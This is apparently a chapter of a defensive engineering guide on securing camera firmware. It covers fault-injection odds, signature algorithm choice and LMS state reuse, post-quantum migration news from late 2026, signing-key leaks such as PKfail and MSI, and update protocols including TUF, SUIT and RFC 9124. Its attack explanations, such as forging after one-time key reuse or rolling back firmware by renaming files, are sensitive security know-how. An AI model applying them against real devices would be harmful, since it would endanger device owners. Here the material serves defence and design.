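The rates come from different experiments on different devices, so they are only roughly comparable. Even a low success rate can be enough, because an attacker can keep restarting the camera and trying again. At 1.4 percent per attempt, success takes an average of 71 attempts, or about 12 minutes if each restart takes ten seconds. Finding attack settings that work at all can take far longer.

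The defender can also use repetition, by having the camera make the same check twice and requiring both to pass. If a disturbance defeats each check independently, the chance of defeating both falls to 0.014², or about one in 5,100. At ten seconds per attempt, an attacker would need 14 hours on average. The checks are independent only if the attacker cannot predict when the second one happens, so the firmware should wait for a random time between them. It should also treat the check as failed until it passes, and represent "passed" by a long, unusual number instead of a single 1, so that one flipped bit does not count as approval. The maker can build these measures into its own bootloaders but not into the ROM, so the choice of chip matters here too. Some chips have sensors that reset them when the voltage or clock leaves its normal range. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection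 Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) presents a timing-fault monitor that chip designers can build in, but a camera maker cannot add one to a finished chip.

Attackers can also target the storage chip. Fukami and Buurke aimed electromagnetic pulses at three storage chips from one manufacturer, each with a protected area that normally accepts only data authenticated with a secret key. They overwrote the protected data on two of the three without knowing the key. Device makers use this area for version counters, public keys and the record of whether the bootloader is locked, and some chip vendors recommend it for the keys and the lock record. On the example camera, all three should be stored in the processor's fuses. They are not immune to attack there, but an attacker can no longer change them by tampering with a separate chip.

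Hard resin over the chips and a switch that detects when the case is opened make an attack slower and more likely to break the camera. That will be enough to deter most attackers, provided the opened camera holds no secrets shared with the rest of the fleet. The maker should remove any such secrets before paying for protection against laser attacks.

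## Choosing signature algorithms and guarding the keys

Secure boot and signed updates assume that only the maker can produce a valid signature. An attacker can defeat them by breaking the signature algorithm mathematically or by obtaining the signing key. The maker can improve its key protection at any time, but the algorithm is harder to change later because no update can alter the boot ROM.

### Comparing the algorithms

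RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the prime numbers whose product forms the public key. ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature, depends on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has approved several post-quantum signatures that should resist quantum attacks. ML-DSA depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA depend only on hash functions.

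The times below are rough estimates for software on a small processor running at 100 MHz. The LMS and XMSS versions use 192-bit hashes and allow 32,768 and 65,536 signatures per key, respectively.

| Scheme | Depends on | Public key | Signature | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | Factoring | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | 20 to 50 ms |
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 10 to 50 ms |
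| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | About 50 ms |
| LMS | A hash function | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | About 12 ms |
| XMSS | A hash function | 52 bytes | 1,636 bytes | About 60 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s | A hash function | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | About 60 ms |

The time needed to check a signature is a poor reason to choose one algorithm over another, because the same processor needs about half a second to hash a one-megabyte bootloader whichever algorithm is used to sign it.

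The fuses work with any signature scheme because the key hash they hold is always the same size. The constraint is the boot ROM, which must contain the code that checks signatures. LMS suits a ROM well because the ROM already has a hash function, and LMS adds little more than a loop around it. ML-DSA needs its own arithmetic code and more working memory.

### Why an LMS key must never repeat a state

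An LMS key is a numbered set of one-time keys under a single public key. XMSS works in much the same way. The state is the number of the next unused one-time key, and the signer must advance it after every signature.

With the version in the table, one signature works like this:

1. The signer hashes the file to 192 bits and splits the result into 48 digits, each from 0 to 15.
2. The signer subtracts each digit from 15, adds up the 48 results and writes the total as three more digits. These are the checksum.
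3. The one-time key consists of 51 secret numbers. The signer hashes each number as many times as the value of its digit, and the 51 results form the main part of the signature.
4. The camera hashes each result the remaining number of times, up to 15. It then combines the 51 end values through a hash tree and compares the top of the tree with the public key.

If a digit is 9, the signature contains a secret number hashed nine times. A forger can hash it once more to get the value for 10, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for 8. Raising a digit of the file's hash lowers the checksum, so the forgery fails because it would also require lowering at least one checksum digit.

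Now suppose the signer uses the same one-time key for a second file, whose digit in that position is 4. The attacker can now produce every value from 4 to 15. On average, two signatures put a random digit within reach with probability

1 − (1/16) × Σ (k/16)² ≈ 0.697, with k running from 0 to 15

The probability that all 48 digits are within reach is 0.697⁴⁸, or about one in 33 million. The checksum makes a match rarer, so the forger may need billions of tries. But each try only requires changing an unimportant field in a short manifest and rehashing it, which a graphics card can do billions of times within minutes.

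A signing service can break the rule without anyone acting recklessly. If an administrator restores Monday's backup on Thursday, the state returns to Monday's number and the service reuses the keys it has used since then. Two servers that share a copy of the key for reliability will eventually use the same number. A copied virtual machine also repeats numbers, as does a service that crashes after releasing a signature but before saving the new state.

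For this reason NIST requires signers to use LMS and XMSS inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without revealing the key. The service should save the new state before it releases the signature, so that a crash wastes a one-time key instead of reusing it. A maker that needs two modules should divide the one-time keys between them. Every LMS signature contains the number of its one-time key, so the release script can reject any signature whose number is already in the log. The camera can't make this check because it doesn't see everything the maker signs.

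SLH-DSA has no state to manage because it chooses from so many keys that a harmful number of repeats is practically impossible, but its signatures are nearly five times as large as those of LMS.

### The news of November and December 2026

In early November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with human cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to attack old 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one result makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that a single forgery takes four billion queries and that the computation required fell by a factor of 3.5.

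If those queries are requests to the signing service, answering them all at 1,000 a second would take 46 days. A camera maker signs perhaps a few hundred files a year, so it would notice the extra requests. Factoring is the greater danger because it requires only the public key, which every camera contains. A maker that still has 1,024-bit keys in cameras already in use should plan to replace them.

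At the end of November, the AI company Anthropic published results on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA, including a new quantum attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. It gains its advantage as the size of each structured component grows, but ML-DSA keeps that size fixed and gets stronger by adding components.

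Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that existing ML-DSA users do nothing for now and that those planning to adopt it watch for guidance from standards bodies. CIRG advises continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms but thinks improvements to the attack are likely. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, and hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA do not use lattices, so the attack does not apply to them.

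On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because their algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's life (Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*). Buyers who neglect this now may have to replace the hardware later. The NSA also wants devices to have spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists the full advisory's six steps, which include replacing or reconfiguring code signing and triaging systems that cannot be upgraded.

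*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, published in October, gives 2030 as the date for phasing out older systems. Encryption Consulting, which sells encryption services, still gives 2035 as the final date, but Otto reports that an executive order has moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

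CNSA 2.0 includes ML-DSA-87 for signatures, and LMS or XMSS for signing firmware. It leaves out SLH-DSA, although NIST has standardised it. Firmware signing has the earliest date on the NSA's schedule. According to Encryption Consulting, signers should have supported and preferred the new algorithms from 2025.

These dates do not bind a company that sells cameras for car parks, but they will probably influence which algorithms chip manufacturers put in their next boot ROMs, and therefore which chips the company can buy.

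On 3 December, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). These authorities sign the certificates that prove a website's identity. Google cites increased urgency but gives no technical reason.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The weaknesses are also unrelated to the lattice results. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

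RSA and elliptic curves are obvious candidates, since the statement recommends the new standards on the grounds that they rely on different mathematics. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Google's decision could reflect a weakness in P-256, or simply caution by a company that already wanted to move. The statement gives indirect reassurance about hash functions, because one of the NIST standards it describes as unaffected, SLH-DSA, depends only on them.

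### A camera whose first key is fixed

Suppose the example fleet is already installed on poles, with boot ROMs that can check only RSA-3072 signatures. If someone later finds a practical way to compute an RSA signing key from its public key, they can read the public key from one stolen camera and sign firmware that all 5,000 cameras will accept.

A contributor to the online discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography* proposed the name "trust now, forge later" for this risk, and the NSA uses the same phrase. A camera installed in 2027 with a ten-year service life will still be running in 2037, and a forger can put a current version number on a forged firmware file. The discussion also includes the objection that nobody is likely to install firmware with a forged 2025 signature on a computer in 2035, which may be true of an office computer but not of such a camera. Cars face the same problem for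 longer, because they stay in service for 10 to 20 years and their boot ROMs and root keys often cannot change after manufacture, as Medam and Bruce (2026) point out in *Automotive HSMs*.

The maker can still add protection to installed cameras despite the fixed key. The software that downloads updates is replaceable, so one ordinary update can add an LMS public key and the code to check LMS signatures. From then on, the camera installs a download only if its RSA and LMS signatures are both valid, so a forged RSA signature is no longer enough to get malicious firmware through the update server. The maker has to send this update before RSA signatures can be forged, because after that the camera cannot tell the maker's update from a forger's.

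Someone who opens the camera can still get past this by writing a new first bootloader, with a forged RSA signature, straight to the storage chip. The ROM will accept it. An intruder who has gained administrator rights over the network could do the same to keep access after a restart. No update can fix this. Some chips have spare fuses for a second key, which helps if the first key leaks, but the ROM will still use RSA.

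Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted by gHale, says of equipment with factory-set cryptography, "You can't patch your way to post-quantum on that gear." That is true of a camera's first signature check, which is fixed in ROM, but updates can change the later checks. The maker should require a post-quantum check in the ROM of its next camera. It has no reason to take down 5,000 working cameras in December 2026, since nobody has published a practical attack on RSA-3072.

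The maker also has more time to replace signature algorithms than encryption, provided the hardware allows the change. An attacker can record encrypted video now and decrypt it in 2035, whereas signatures put cameras at risk only once someone can forge them.

### A hybrid signature for ten years

For its next camera, the maker finds a chip whose ROM can check RSA-3072 and LMS signatures. Each release contains five signed items: two bootloaders, the kernel with its settings and root hash, the model package and the update manifest. With one release a month for ten years, the maker needs 600 signatures.

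The maker chooses the LMS set with 32,768 one-time keys because its signatures are only 120 bytes longer than those of the smaller set, which has 1,024 keys. The smaller set would be enough in theory, but it would leave only 424 keys for failed builds, test releases and new hardware versions.

The next table shows what the second signature adds to each release. RSA alone takes 2,304 bytes, including its public key.

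| Second scheme | Five signatures | Public key | Bytes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | 8,100 | 48 | 8,148 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 23,135 | 2,592 | 25,727 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 39,280 | 32 | 39,312 |

LMS makes a 50-megabyte update 0.016 percent larger. Over ten years, that adds about one megabyte to the 6 gigabytes each camera downloads. At start-up, the camera checks four of the five items, which adds about 50 milliseconds on the slow processor assumed earlier. Even SLH-DSA would be practical. A small company that does not sell to national-security buyers could reasonably prefer SLH-DSA to avoid managing state, if it can find a ROM that supports the algorithm.

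One hash can cover both public keys, so the hybrid scheme needs no extra fuses. Encryption Consulting notes that a certificate format combining both kinds of signature is still a draft, and that the practical way to sign code is to put two separate signatures on the same file.

The camera must require both signatures. If it accepts either one, an attacker only has to forge the weaker. It must also treat a missing signature as invalid, or the attacker can delete the LMS signature and forge the other.

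The two signatures protect against different failures. If someone breaks RSA-3072 in 2032, the camera still rejects forged firmware because of LMS. If the signing service reuses an LMS state in 2028, RSA still protects the fleet while the maker replaces the LMS key. Once RSA is broken, however, preventing forgery depends entirely on never reusing an LMS state.

For the classical half, RSA-3072 is a better choice than P-256 until Google or someone else explains the Chrome decision. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes, 288 fewer than an RSA-3072 signature, but that saving doesn't justify changing a ROM that already supports RSA.

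Requiring two signatures means that if the maker loses either signing key, every camera will refuse all further updates. The maker can back up the RSA key in a second module. It must not copy the LMS key in the same way, because the copy would have the same state. The second module instead needs its own set of one-time keys from the beginning.

### Two leaks of platform keys

An attacker who has the signing key can sign malicious firmware without breaking the signature algorithm. In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed a problem it called PKfail. AMI, which supplies the UEFI firmware in many PCs, had given manufacturers a sample platform key, the top key in a PC's secure boot, and expected them to replace it before sale. The key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", but manufacturers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro shipped products with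 the key.

Someone then put the private half of one such key in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. More than 200 models relied on that key. Binarly's full list of models with test keys had almost 900 entries, covering firmware released between 2012 and 2024. In September 2024, two months after the disclosure, the company reported that 791 of about 10,000 firmware images submitted to its free scanner still contained a test key.

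Owners of those PCs can install firmware with a new platform key. Customers of the PC maker MSI had a worse problem in 2023, when a ransomware group published files it had stolen from the company. Binarly found that the files included signing keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, covering 116 MSI products. Boot Guard keeps the hash of the key in fuses, so an update cannot replace the key.

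The factory test described earlier, in which the camera must reject firmware signed with the development key, would catch a mistake like PKfail but not a theft like MSI's. Dealing with theft requires better key storage and a way to replace keys.

### Storing, using and replacing the keys

The production keys belong in a hardware security module. An intruder who takes over the build server then cannot copy a key, but may still be able to send the module a malicious file to sign. The module therefore needs rules about who can approve a signature.

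The key in the fuses is the root key, and the maker should use it to sign certificates for the working keys, not to sign ordinary releases. Staff should keep it in an offline module in a safe and take it out only to create or replace a working key. If a working key leaks, the maker can use the root key to certify a new one and revoke the old one, but if the root key leaks, the maker is in MSI's position. Before ordering chips, the maker should check that they support this arrangement.

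A root key that signs so rarely can use a very small LMS set, such as one with 32 one-time keys and 1,380-byte signatures. The certificate contains the root's two signatures and the working key's two public keys, which add about 2,200 bytes to each signed item, or 11 kilobytes per release. Thirty-two signatures are enough for five working keys and 27 replacements, and staff can record each use by hand.

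Separate working keys limit the damage from a leak. The example maker needs different keys for the boot stages, the model package and the update manifest, so that someone who steals the model key cannot sign a kernel. A second product line needs its own root and working keys. Engineers can keep the development key on ordinary computers, because no customer's camera accepts it.

More than one person should approve each production signature. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance each year of taking over any one approver's login, the yearly risk of a fraudulent approval is 2 percent with only one approver. Requiring any two of three approvers reduces it to about 0.12 percent and lets signing continue when one person is away. This assumes that the three logins fail independently, which is untrue if all three people use the same laptop image or one administrator can reset their passwords. Using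 the root key should require more people, such as three of five, and copies of the root module should be kept in two buildings.

Each entry in the signing log should include the file's hash, the version, the key, the LMS number and the names of the approvers. The signing service should send the log to a separate system that the service's administrators cannot edit. Someone should compare the log with the list of releases once a week. A signature that matches no release means a mistake or an intruder, and the logged hash identifies the file to look for on the cameras.

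Finally, the maker has to practise replacing a key, because an untested plan may depend on a password that only a former employee knew. Once a year, staff pretend that the manifest key has leaked. They take out the root key, certify a replacement, revoke the old key and send the change to 20 test cameras, which must accept the new key and reject a file signed with the old one. One of the cameras should be off during the exercise and switched on a month later, since some of the real fleet will be offline when a key does leak.

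The exercise also measures how long the fleet would be exposed. If gathering the approvers and signing takes six hours and cameras check in once a day, the last online camera changes keys about 30 hours after the alarm. Until then, a thief with the old key can still sign updates that that camera will accept.

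## Delivering updates that the device fetches itself

A camera gets a replacement key the same way it gets new firmware, by asking the update server once a day. The signature on the reply shows who approved the update. The camera must still check, in the right order, that the update is meant for this type of device, is the newest one and works.

### The procedure in order

*RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) lists attacks on firmware updates and the manifest field that counters each one. The table applies most of this list to the example camera.

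| Step | What it prevents | If the step is missing or out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the server once a day | Months on firmware with known flaws | Fixes never arrive |
| 2. Fetch the manifest, up to a fixed limit such as 64 kilobytes | A reply large enough to fill the memory | The camera crashes before it has checked anything |
| 3. Check the manifest's signatures | Updates from anyone but the maker | If the camera reads other fields first, a malformed one can exploit a bug in the reading program |
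| 4. Compare the device type | Genuine firmware for another product | The camera may never start again |
| 5. Compare the version with the stored minimum | A return to an old release with known flaws | Every release the maker ever signed will install |
| 6. Compare the expiry date with the time | An outdated manifest presented as current | An attacker can hide a fix indefinitely |
| 7. Fetch the image, up to the size in the manifest | An endless download | The storage fills up |
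| 8. Check the image's size and hash | A damaged or replaced image | Nothing protects the image, because the signature covers only the manifest |
| 9. Write the image to the spare slot | A power cut halfway through | Overwriting the running version can leave no working one |
| 10. Restart | A fix that sits unused in storage | The flaw stays open although the update has arrived |
| 11. Check the signatures again at start-up | A swap of the image after step 8 | The camera runs the swapped image |
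| 12. Confirm that the new version works | A genuine update that fails on this camera | The camera keeps restarting a broken version |
| 13. Raise the stored minimum version | A later return to the old release | Before step 12, it blocks the way back; if it never happens, step 5 has nothing to compare with |

A camera with too little memory to hold a 50-megabyte image has to write the image to the spare slot as it arrives. It must then read the slot back, hash its contents and mark the slot as ready only if the hash matches. The hash has to cover the entire slot, because RFC 9124 also describes an attacker who adds code after the end of a genuine image.

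### Recovering with the spare slot

The camera stores two complete copies of its software and runs one while it updates the other. If the power fails during step 9, it starts the old copy and begins the download again.

After step 10, the bootloader gives the new version three attempts of up to ten minutes each. To pass, the new version must process at least ten frames a second, find the person in its stored test picture and complete a call to the update server. If all three attempts fail, the bootloader goes back to the old slot. The server call is the most important test for an outbound-only camera because nobody can connect to the camera to repair a broken network setting. At 20 poles a day, one technician would need 250 working days to repair 5,000 cameras by hand.

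An attacker who blocks the network during the test can make a good update look broken. They gain little, because they could have blocked the download anyway, but the camera should report the failure and retry the same release the next day.

Blocking old versions makes recovery harder. Once the camera raises its stored minimum version, the bootloader also refuses the old version in the other slot, so the camera has no fallback if the new copy becomes damaged. The camera should copy the confirmed version into the second slot before it raises the minimum. If a fault appears in the new version later, the maker can re-sign the old code with a higher version number, provided the old code has no serious security flaw.

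The stored minimum belongs in the processor's fuses, but a chip has a limited number of them. If it sets aside 64 fuses and each release burns one, monthly releases would use them up in just over five years. The maker can instead give each release a second number that rises only when the release fixes a serious flaw, and burn a fuse only when that number rises. The ordinary release number, which the camera keeps in normal storage, tracks the releases in between.

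### Why an encrypted connection does not replace the signature

An encrypted connection proves which server the camera has reached and stops anyone on the path from changing the data, but it doesn't protect the files stored on the server. If an intruder replaces the firmware there, the server sends the replacement over a valid encrypted connection. Many makers also pay a delivery network to hold copies of large files, so the connection ends at a machine they do not run. The server needs its key at all times, so the key cannot be kept offline.

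The signature protects the file between the signing module and the camera, no matter who stores it, so The Update Framework, a published design for secure software updates, has to work without encryption. Encryption is still useful because it hides which cameras run an old version, and an attacker has to defeat it before sending the camera an outdated manifest.

### Attacks that use only genuine files

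In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an old release to a camera running a newer one, such as the two-year-old release 40 to a camera running release 52. The old release has a genuine signature, so only the version check stops the camera from installing it. The check doesn't protect a camera that has been in a warehouse since release 38, because release 40 is newer than the release it has installed. RFC 9124 treats this as a separate threat, and stopping it requires an expiry date or an online check.

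Withholding an update is simpler. The attacker keeps sending the same outdated manifest, which was accurate when the maker signed it, so the camera finds nothing to install. The Update Framework calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

An attacker can also mix parts from different releases. Suppose the image-processing software in release 52 outputs colour channels in a new order, and the attacker pairs it with the model package from release 47. Both parts carry valid signatures and the camera starts normally, but red coats reach the model as blue, and it may detect people less reliably. To prevent this, one manifest has to cover the whole release, as the model package's manifest does for its own files, and the camera has to accept all of it or none. The camera still only needs to download the parts whose hashes have changed, such as the 10-megabyte model.

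### How long an attacker can hide an update

Suppose each manifest expires seven days after the maker signs it, and the maker signs a new one every day, even when the firmware hasn't changed. An attacker on the network has stolen the update server's certificate key and can answer in its place. At noon on 1 March the maker signs the day's manifest, and a minute later it releases an urgent fix with a new manifest. The attacker keeps sending the noon manifest.

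That manifest expires at noon on 8 March. If the camera calls at 11:59 each day, it accepts the manifest one last time on 8 March and finds it expired on 9 March. In general, the time until the camera detects the problem is at most

L + P + c

where L is the manifest's lifetime, P is the polling interval and c is how far the camera's clock runs behind. With a correct clock, the limit is 7 + 1 = 8 days. Without an expiry date, there is no limit.

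A two-day lifetime would cut the limit to three days. But if the signing service failed, the maker would have only one day to repair it before 5,000 healthy cameras reported an attack, compared with six days under a seven-day lifetime.

A camera that detects an expired manifest still lacks the update. It should report the problem over the connection it uses for alerts and keep detecting people, because shutting down would let the attacker disable it. Attestation can reveal the attack sooner. If the attacker forwards the camera's signed report, the maker's server detects the old version within a day of the release, and if the attacker withholds it, the server detects that the report is missing.

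### A camera without a trustworthy clock

The eight-day limit offers no protection if an attacker can set the camera's clock. Many cheap devices have no clock battery, so after a power cut they start at a fixed date and get the time from a server. Basic time replies are unsigned, so an attacker can reply with last month's date and the camera will accept last month's manifest as valid.

In RFC 9124, Moran and colleagues suggest showing the expiry date to a user, who normally knows what day it is, or asking a trusted online time service. Nobody is standing at the pole, so the example camera needs the time service:

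1. The camera sends a random number.
2. The service signs that number together with the current time.
3. The camera checks the signature and the number, and discards any reply that took more than ten seconds.

The attacker cannot predict the number, so an old reply never matches, and the time is wrong by at most ten seconds. Between calls the camera keeps its own time. A crystal that is off by 50 parts per million drifts about 4 seconds a day, which is negligible over a seven-day lifetime.

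The time service should not use LMS signatures, because 5,000 cameras each receiving one reply per day would use up 32,768 one-time keys in less than a week. A stateless scheme such as ML-DSA avoids this.

A device that cannot reach a trusted time service can still reject any time earlier than the newest signing date it has seen in a valid manifest. An attacker then cannot set the clock back past that date, but can still freeze it there. RFC 9124 also lets makers use timestamps as version numbers, provided the device only compares them with each other and never treats them as the current time. This protects against rollback to older firmware but does not stop an attacker from withholding new updates.

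The camera should also record the time once, at the start of an update, and use that time for every expiry check, as The Update Framework requires. A 50-megabyte image takes 67 minutes to download at 100 kilobits a second, and a manifest that was valid at the start could expire before the download finishes.

### Separate keys for separate promises

Signing a manifest every day for ten years takes about 3,650 signatures, which the LMS key can supply. But if two people have to approve each signature, that is 7,300 approvals, nearly all for unchanged firmware, and they will soon stop reading what they approve. Automating the signing means keeping the manifest key online, where an intruder could use it to sign malicious firmware.

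The Update Framework solves this by dividing the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key belongs | What a thief can do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Offline | Little, because cameras also require a matching snapshot and timestamp |
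| Snapshot | Which versions of the targets files belong together | Offline | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Online | Hide new releases until the snapshot expires |

A role can require signatures from several keys, so that an attacker who steals one key cannot sign for that role. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that all the signed files have expiry dates. Only the timestamp needs frequent renewal, which can be automated because the timestamp key cannot approve new firmware.

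When the camera checks for an update, it first looks for a newer root file and then fetches the timestamp file. If the timestamp's version has not changed, the camera stops. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot, the targets file and finally the firmware, checking each against the one before it.

Replacing a key works even for a camera that has been off for years. If the camera has root file 3 and the current one is 6, it fetches 4, 5 and 6 in order. It accepts each file only if enough of the previous file's keys and enough of the new file's keys have signed it.

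The framework also handles fast-forward attacks, in which someone who has stolen the online key signs a timestamp file with an enormous version number, so that every genuine timestamp after it looks like a rollback. To recover, the camera deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot key, which resets the version count. A counter stored in fuses cannot be reset, which is a good reason to burn a fuse only after the new version has passed its tests.

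Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the framework and says that it addresses a "pretty narrow threat model". That criticism is partly fair for a desktop program whose user would hear about an urgent update elsewhere. A camera on a pole has no such user, and an attacker who withholds a fix keeps open a flaw that they may already know how to exploit.

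Uptane adapts the same four roles to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two sets of files. One is signed with offline keys and lists every image the suppliers have approved. The other is signed with online keys and specifies which of those images a particular car should install. A computer that does the full check installs an image only if its entries in the two sets match, so an intruder who gains control of the online keys can choose only among approved images. The least powerful computers check only one signature. This arrangement would suit a roadside cabinet with several devices from different companies, but a single camera gains little from it.

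SUIT, from the IETF, is a compact manifest format. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, designed it for devices too small for a general-purpose update program. The manifest lists simple commands, such as "compare the device type", "fetch" and "copy", for the device to carry out in order. The device must check the signature before reading anything else, and must reject a manifest whose sequence number is lower than that of its current one. The format allows several signatures over the same manifest, which suits the combination of RSA and LMS on the maker's next camera.

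The SUIT format supports expiry dates only through an optional extension. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) defines a "use before" date, and a device that does not support the extension must reject any manifest that uses it. A maker who wants to add expiry dates to an existing fleet must therefore first send an update without one that adds support for the extension. Neither document was final in September 2026, when the IETF's status page, *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, showed the format waiting for publication because of a missing reference and the extension still under review.

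A microcontroller with one firmware image can use SUIT alone, with the expiry extension if it has a clock. A device that installs many separate packages benefits from all four roles in The Update Framework. Fuchsia's *Software Update System* describes an operating system that uses the framework with some changes.

The example camera falls in between and needs only two files. The first is a manifest that lists every part of the release, which makes a separate snapshot unnecessary. Two people approve it, and it expires after 90 days. The second is a timestamp file containing the manifest's hash. An automated process signs it every day, and it expires after seven days. An attacker on the network can hide an update for eight days, and one who steals the timestamp key can hide it for about 91.

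### What 12,000 firmware images contained

Many products leave out even basic checks. *Your Firmware Has Arrived* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies 381 published flaws related to firmware updates and introduces ChkUp, a program that finds where a device receives new firmware and traces the path through web pages, scripts and compiled programs to the final restart. Along that path, ChkUp looks for checks of the firmware's signature, integrity, version and device type.

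The researchers ran ChkUp on 12,000 firmware images from eight makers, mainly of network equipment. It traced the path in 10,670 of them and raised 15,132 alerts. To see how many alerts were real, they examined 150 images. They ran some in an emulator, fed them unsuitable firmware and watched whether the update went through. They analysed the rest by hand. The work led to 25 CVE numbers.

Of the 271 alerts on the 150 images, 221 were correct and 50, or 18 percent, were wrong, so the 15,132 should not count as confirmed flaws. The paper's false-positive rate of 5.3 percent is lower because it is the share of all the checks in order that were wrongly flagged.

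Including cases that ChkUp missed, 85 of the 150 images had no signature check, and 105 had a weak integrity check. Of the weak checks, 39.0 percent used CRC, a checksum meant for accidental errors, and 23.8 percent used MD5, an outdated hash function. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would not help the images without a signature, since a hash alone does not show who made the firmware.

Some devices' update checks relied on data that an attacker could change. The RSA signature on firmware for one series of TP-Link routers did not cover the file's header, which held the MD5 value, so an attacker could change the header and recompute the value. A series of D-Link devices read the new version number from the file's name, so renaming an old file made it look new. On a Netgear router with the same weakness, the researchers rolled back the firmware by renaming an old file and also installed altered firmware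 with a matching CRC.

The sample cannot show how common these faults are in cameras sold today. It contains only firmware that makers publish for download, including old versions, and most of it is for network equipment such as routers and switches. The sample also included cameras, which raised more alerts about version and device type than most other devices.

No later study has repeated the scan, so there is no good evidence that the checks have improved since. Newer studies count published flaws instead, and their totals depend heavily on what counts as an update flaw. *Update at Your Own Risk* (Usman) searched 159,463 entries from 2016 to 2023 and kept 658 that concerned updates, including 236 for firmware. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found 14,389 candidates for 2020 to 2024. Its total is probably so much larger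 because many flaw reports mention an update only as the remedy.

Chen and colleagues sorted their candidates by automatic text matching. They attributed 50.5 percent of those from 2022 on to added settings and scripts, 5.8 percent to added or replaced program modules, and the rest to the update process itself. The yearly number of module flaws rose from 32 to 335, although the paper describes this more than tenfold rise as "nearly 5×" in one place and 857 percent in another. These figures are too rough to measure a trend. The five new flaws that the researchers found by hand are better evidence. They came from examining the update process of 200 devices from 23 makers, and all were in features that let owners customise the device. One was in a popular IP camera that accepts custom scripts. The camera checked the script file less strictly than the firmware, and an attacker could hide a command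 in the file's name, much as researchers had done with the Wi-Fi name on the Wyze cameras.

### When the owner wants different firmware

Owners have good reasons to customise a camera. A town may want to run its own detector, or to keep its cameras working after the maker has closed down. The example camera's fuses accept only the maker's key, so secure boot blocks the owner's firmware as well as a thief's.

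An owner may also want to refuse an update. RFC 9124 gives the example of someone who bought a device for a feature that a later update removes, and it classes firmware installed without the owner's approval as a threat. Its remedy is for the camera to require two signatures, one from the maker and one from the owner. An owner such as a town can then test each release on a few cameras before signing it, but urgent fixes also have to wait for the town's signature.

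Chen and colleagues propose a system called IMUP, in which the owner chooses among modules from the maker, such as motion detection without cloud recognition. The maker's server assembles the chosen set. Signing thousands of different combinations from scratch would be slow, so IMUP uses a chameleon hash, which allows

C(m, r) = C(m′, r′)

Here m is the old module, m′ is the new one, and r and r′ are numbers stored with them. Finding an r′ that gives the new module the same hash as the old one is infeasible with an ordinary hash function, but here anyone who holds a secret called the trapdoor can calculate it for any new module. The server can therefore swap modules without changing the hashes, and the device checks every combination against the same stored list. In a test with 30,000 requests, the server produced the firmware 2.9 times as fast as with a conventional package manager, and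 the devices were out of action for about a sixth as long.

IMUP does not let the owner install their own code, because every module still comes from the maker. It also weakens the protection of the maker's key, because the server needs the trapdoor for each new combination of modules and so must keep it online. Someone who steals the trapdoor can give a malicious module the same hash as a genuine one. The Update Framework forbids using online keys for this purpose.

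As a second barrier, IMUP requires anyone who builds a firmware image to solve a computing puzzle. Chen and colleagues calculate that even with 95 percent of the secret key, a forger would need over 300 times the server's computing effort. But they also assume that the forger has 1,000 times the server's computing power. Unless the figure of 300 already allows for that, the forger would finish sooner than the server. Someone who stole the whole key would only have to solve the puzzle.

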